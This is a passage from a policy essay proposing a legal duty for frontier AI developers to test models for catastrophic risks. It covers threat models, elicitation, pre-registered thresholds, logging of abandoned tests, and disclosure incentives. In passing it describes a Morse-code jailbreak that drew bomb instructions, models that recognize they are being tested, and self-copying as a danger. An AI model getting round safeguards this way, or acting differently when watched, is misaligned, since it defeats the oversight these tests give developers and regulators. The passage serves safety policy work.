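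The three state laws require less searching for dangers than any other AI law in the table, and none sets a minimum standard for the search. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they appear to be a coordinated set. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

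### The core duty

A legislature could write the missing standard in a few lines, using the minerals rule's tests of reasonable design and good faith:

> Before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, and again before releasing it, a large developer must carry out an inquiry reasonably designed to find out whether the model could contribute to a catastrophic risk. The developer must conduct the inquiry in good faith, follow up warning signs, and report what it did and what it found. A developer does not breach this section by finding a danger, or by missing one that a reasonable inquiry would also have missed.

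The last sentence reflects the limits of current tests, which cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

This wording alone leaves a lot unspecified. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of frontier AI start mostly with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge improves, though it accepts that some requirements can be rules from the start. A legislature could follow this advice by putting the core duty in the statute and letting an agency maintain a short list of minimum steps.

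Much of the first list could come from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on tests for chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to write it. The checklist covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it with a full account of a very bad test. But many of its criteria imply a step in the testing. If a developer has to say whether it compared its grading software with human experts, a law can also require the comparison.

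### Which dangers to test for

The list of dangers can start with those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but an entry such as "help with biological weapons" is too broad to test. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe a threat model, meaning the kind of attacker, the weapon, and the AI model's abilities that would help. Their example is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a known dangerous pathogen. A test built around that group shows little about how much the model could help a professional laboratory.

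For biology, Kolt and colleagues list eight abilities that tests could look for, from telling users which dangerous agents are easiest to obtain to helping turn one into a weapon. For cybersecurity, their list includes finding unknown flaws in software, writing malicious programs and copying the model itself to other machines. A developer could leave out an item if it explained why the item did not apply, for example because its model cannot run software.

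A fixed list will miss dangers that nobody has thought of. The Singapore Consensus describes a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the model's release. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve developers' frameworks they scored earned close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. The minimum steps should therefore include some open-ended testing by people who did not write the list.

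### Drawing out a model's abilities

A developer can make a model look weak by testing it lazily. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that scores 47% on a test under standard conditions, but 64% when it has extra software, more computing time and five attempts, of which the best counts. They also cite research in which single improvements of this kind made models perform about as well as much larger ones. Moderately skilled attackers could use many of these methods.

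A minimum standard could require the developer to:

- test the version it will release, or estimate how far an earlier version differs from it
- test with the safeguards on and with them off
- give the model the tools that a realistic attacker would have
- try known ways round the safeguards, and record how long it spent trying.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what an attacker could get after defeating them. If the model refuses 300 requests, nobody learns whether it knows the answers. Developers also need to test the model with its safeguards on, because removing them can damage its abilities. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of one model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them.

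The agency should avoid prescribing exact prompts or software, which would soon be out of date. It could instead require effort comparable to that of the attacker in the threat model, and let the developer justify its budget. For example, a developer would find it hard to justify spending only two days imitating an attacker who is assumed to have six months.

### Warning signs and deeper testing

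The SEC requires due diligence when a company has reason to believe that its minerals may come from the region. A duty for AI needs a measurable equivalent of that trigger, such as STREAM's "rule-out" threshold, a score so low on an easy test that the model very probably lacks the ability in question. In one of STREAM's examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% probably cannot give expert advice in the laboratory, but one that scores 60% or more might be able to, so the developer has to investigate further.

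The developer should choose the threshold and deposit it with an outside body before running the test. Otherwise the developer could see a score of 63% and then decide that the threshold should be 65%.

An average can also hide a serious failure. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report the highest score alongside the mean where informative, because one dangerous answer may matter more than hundreds of harmless ones. The agency could therefore treat any answer that would materially help an attacker as a warning sign, whatever the average. Other warning signs should include evidence that the model recognized the test, or a specific concern from an employee or outside tester.

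Deeper testing might mean a human uplift study, in which researchers give people a difficult task and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Such studies come closer to real misuse, but researchers cannot recruit terrorists, and for safety they may ask participants to make a harmless substitute for a pathogen. Planning an attack on paper is easier to study, but many of the specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that it resembles real attempts. A report should list which of these compromises the researchers made.

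The people who interpret the results also need time. McCaslin and colleagues note that for some past releases, these people had only hours or days. A law could set a minimum interval between the last major test and release, and lengthen it when a warning sign appears.

### Null, partial and abandoned tests

A developer that runs many tests and publishes only the best result can mislead readers without falsifying anything. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in response to 300 independent requests. If the developer runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one produces no harmful answers is about 40%.

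*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks whether the developer also tested earlier versions of the model and left out the results. It also asks how the developer dealt with the "file drawer", researchers' term for unpublished results.

The simplest rule would require a developer to log each test of a listed danger before starting it and to account for every entry in its report. The report would include tests that found nothing, because they show where the developer looked. If the developer ran only part of a test, it would state how many questions it used and how it chose them. If it abandoned a test, it would give the date, the reason and any results so far, since it might have stopped because the test was going badly.

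The log can stay confidential and still be hard to alter. *Evaluation Cards* mentions filing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that changes if anyone edits the text. An agency could hold the hash of a test plan without seeing the plan. In a dispute, the developer would produce the plan and anyone could check that it matched the hash. Hashes would not reveal tests the developer never logged, so the rule would still depend on employees and auditors to find them.

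### Internal use and later changes

Developers use models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems that new models run on. Their definition includes models that are also on sale, because the danger comes from the work and the access it requires. A law could use this definition to decide when the first inquiry is due.

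They would give priority to four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- which safeguards it applies to internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. A report due only at release would not cover a model while it spent a year writing training data internally. Developers should conduct the inquiry before wide internal use. Anthropic set a precedent with Claude Mythos Preview when it set aside 24 hours for alignment stress-testing before making the model widely available to staff.

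Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead in these reports, because others can later use their statements against them. That is true only if someone can compare the statements with the evidence. They acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to do so without access, though they cite a recent exception in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models.

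Reports also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal that developers update their reports whenever a change invalidates the earlier argument for safety, with longer reports for bigger changes. A routine quarterly report could then mostly confirm the last one. The duty could require new tests after events such as further training, a connection to new tools or the discovery of a new way around the safeguards.

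STREAM would also have developers predict how much the model's performance might improve with better techniques over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they publish its weights. A law should protect honest forecasts of this kind, as securities law does.

### Records

A duty of inquiry won't work unless the evidence is kept. The SEC dropped its proposal to make companies keep reviewable records of their minerals inquiries, which made it almost impossible to prove that a search was cursory. An AI developer should keep the test log, the prompts and answers, the exact version of the model, the settings and tools, and the graders' scores. It should also record who read the results, when, and whether anyone disagreed about them. Illinois will require audit reports from 2028, and developers must keep them for as long as they offer the model and for five years afterward. The same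 period would suit these records.

### A report on 300 clean trials

The developer whose model gave no harmful answer to any of 300 requests would have to do more work under this duty, because it has tested the model only with the safeguards on. Its report might read as follows. All the further results are invented.

1. We tested whether the model would help a person with an undergraduate science degree and $15,000 to make a known dangerous pathogen. A separate report covers expert users.
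2. We made 300 different requests, once each, to the release version with its safeguards on. Two biologists graded the answers and found none harmful. A failure rate of up to about 1% on requests like these would be consistent with that result.
3. We put the same requests to a copy with its safeguards removed. No answer gave complete instructions, but four gave partial help. We had decided beforehand that one such answer would require further testing.
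4. An outside laboratory then spent three weeks trying to get complete instructions from that copy, using web search and other tools. It did not succeed.
5. In January we made the 300 requests to an earlier version with its safeguards on. Two answers were harmful, and we retrained the model before the tests described above.
6. We abandoned a test of laboratory planning after 40 of 120 tasks because the grading software failed. Biologists graded those 40 answers by hand and found none harmful.
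7. We have withheld the wording of the requests. A government testing institute has read them and confirms that they fit this description.
8. These tests cannot rule out rarer failures, or failures in response to kinds of request that we did not try.

The developer does not claim that its model is safe. If a user finds a new way to extract instructions a month later, every sentence in the disclosure is still true, and the developer has complied as long as its search was reasonable. But if it had stopped after the second item and reported that test honestly, it would have breached the duty of inquiry without writing anything false. Under California's law, the same developer would be in breach only if it had promised more in its framework.

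A misleading version could use the same tests:

1. We tested the model for help with biological weapons before release.
2. Two biologists graded its answers to 300 requests and found none harmful.
3. An outside laboratory spent three weeks trying to obtain complete instructions and did not succeed.
4. We found no sign that the model could help anyone make such a weapon.

The fourth sentence breaches the duty to report accurately, because the four partial answers were such a sign and the developer treated them as one when it called in the laboratory. The other sentences are true, but deleting the fourth would not make the report lawful, because the report would still omit the test without safeguards, the January results and the abandoned test.

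### Would developers test less?

Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2012) studied the same problem for other products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, companies choose how much to learn about their products, and they learn more when they may keep bad results to themselves, which can leave society better off than compulsory disclosure would.

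Suppose a test costs $1 million and is equally likely to go well or badly. Publishing a good result would earn the company $5 million, and publishing a bad one would cost it $10 million. If the company can stay silent about a bad result, it gains an average of $1.5 million by testing. If it must publish either result, it would lose an average of $3.5 million by testing, so it doesn't test.

This is a serious objection to a law that requires developers to publish results but not to test. A duty of inquiry removes the option of not testing, but developers can still choose easy tests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies may have an incentive to do so, and suggests paying outsiders to design the tests as a partial remedy. The minimum steps on elicitation and warning signs address the same weakness.

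The effect of a disclosure duty also depends on the liability rule. The working paper *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006) finds that it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary under strict liability, where companies pay for the harm their products cause even if they weren't careless. A company that will pay anyway gains nothing by hiding the risk. But an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer could pay, which weakens that effect where the potential harm is greatest.

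Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability arising from reporting, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Legislators would have to draw that protection narrowly, so that a developer protected for disclosing 12 harmful answers could still be sued for releasing the model without fixing them.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is more favourable to compulsory disclosure. In its model, voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. This result gives only limited support for compulsory disclosure of AI safety testing, where the worry is too little testing.

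### Boilerplate and secrets

Lawyers may fill the reports with standard paragraphs that fit any model, much as manufacturers described their products to the SEC as "household products". Specific questions make this harder. McCaslin and colleagues ask about things like the question writers' experience and whether anyone independent checked the answer key, rather than asking vaguely how a developer built its test. Outsiders can then score a report, giving one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three model reports from spring 2025.

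McCaslin and colleagues also provide a fill-in template. It would save developers time but could encourage boilerplate, so the parts that require numbers and examples are the most valuable. Even good numbers help only if someone reads them, so an agency would need staff who can tell a demanding test from an easy one.

A detailed report can also help attackers or rivals. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that people could use a dataset of dangerous questions to train a more dangerous model, and that a developer who learns it is behind its competitors may cut back on safety to catch up. It suggests reporting only that a model has passed a threshold, which can be set high to avoid revealing details.

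That would protect secrets but leave readers unable to judge the test. STREAM would let developers withhold hazardous details if they show them to an independent party, such as a government testing institute, and publish that party's statement about them. The public would then have to trust the independent party, but would no longer rely on the developer alone. Most items in the specimen report, such as the number of trials, would be of little use to an attacker anyway.

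### What "reasonable" means without settled norms

AI testing has few settled standards, so developers could fairly complain that they cannot predict what a court will consider reasonable. A court might also accept a weak testing method because it is common.

An agency could begin with steps that at least one company has already promised to take, which would make it hard for competitors to call them impossible. These steps would not be a full answer. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best commitment in the twelve frameworks for each of their criteria would score 54%, three times the median. The law could also state that common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it.

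Schuett and colleagues base their case for broad principles on several assumptions, including that developers can cope with legal uncertainty and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also warn that rules can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. If regulators lack both the staff and the access to judge those practices, vague principles may in effect let developers regulate themselves. In that case, a short list of crude but checkable rules would be better.

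An agency could reduce the uncertainty by publishing anonymous examples of inquiries it has found adequate or inadequate. It could also offer to comment on a test plan before the developer begins. A favourable comment should protect the developer only if the developer follows the plan and discloses any known problems. The protection should end when better methods become available.

### Reporting a danger and releasing the model anyway

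The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because the law requires transparency and then leaves the public to judge, on the principle of "buyer beware". An investor who reads about a risk can decline to buy the shares, but refusing to use an AI model would not protect anyone from dying in an engineered epidemic.

A duty of inquiry alone would not stop a developer from investigating thoroughly, reporting that its model reliably gives instructions for a weapon, and releasing it anyway. To prevent that, legislators would also have to ban the release of models with uncorrected failures. The inquiry would supply the evidence to enforce the ban.

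A milder option is advance notice. The developer would send its report to the government a set number of days before release, and sooner if it had found a serious danger, so that officials could use their other powers. The government would need an office ready to receive these reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that the US government had no clear place to send voluntary reports of dangerous AI capabilities, and that people reporting them had no deadlines to meet. It also warned that people without a trusted channel may publish their findings too early and alert attackers. Notice matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.
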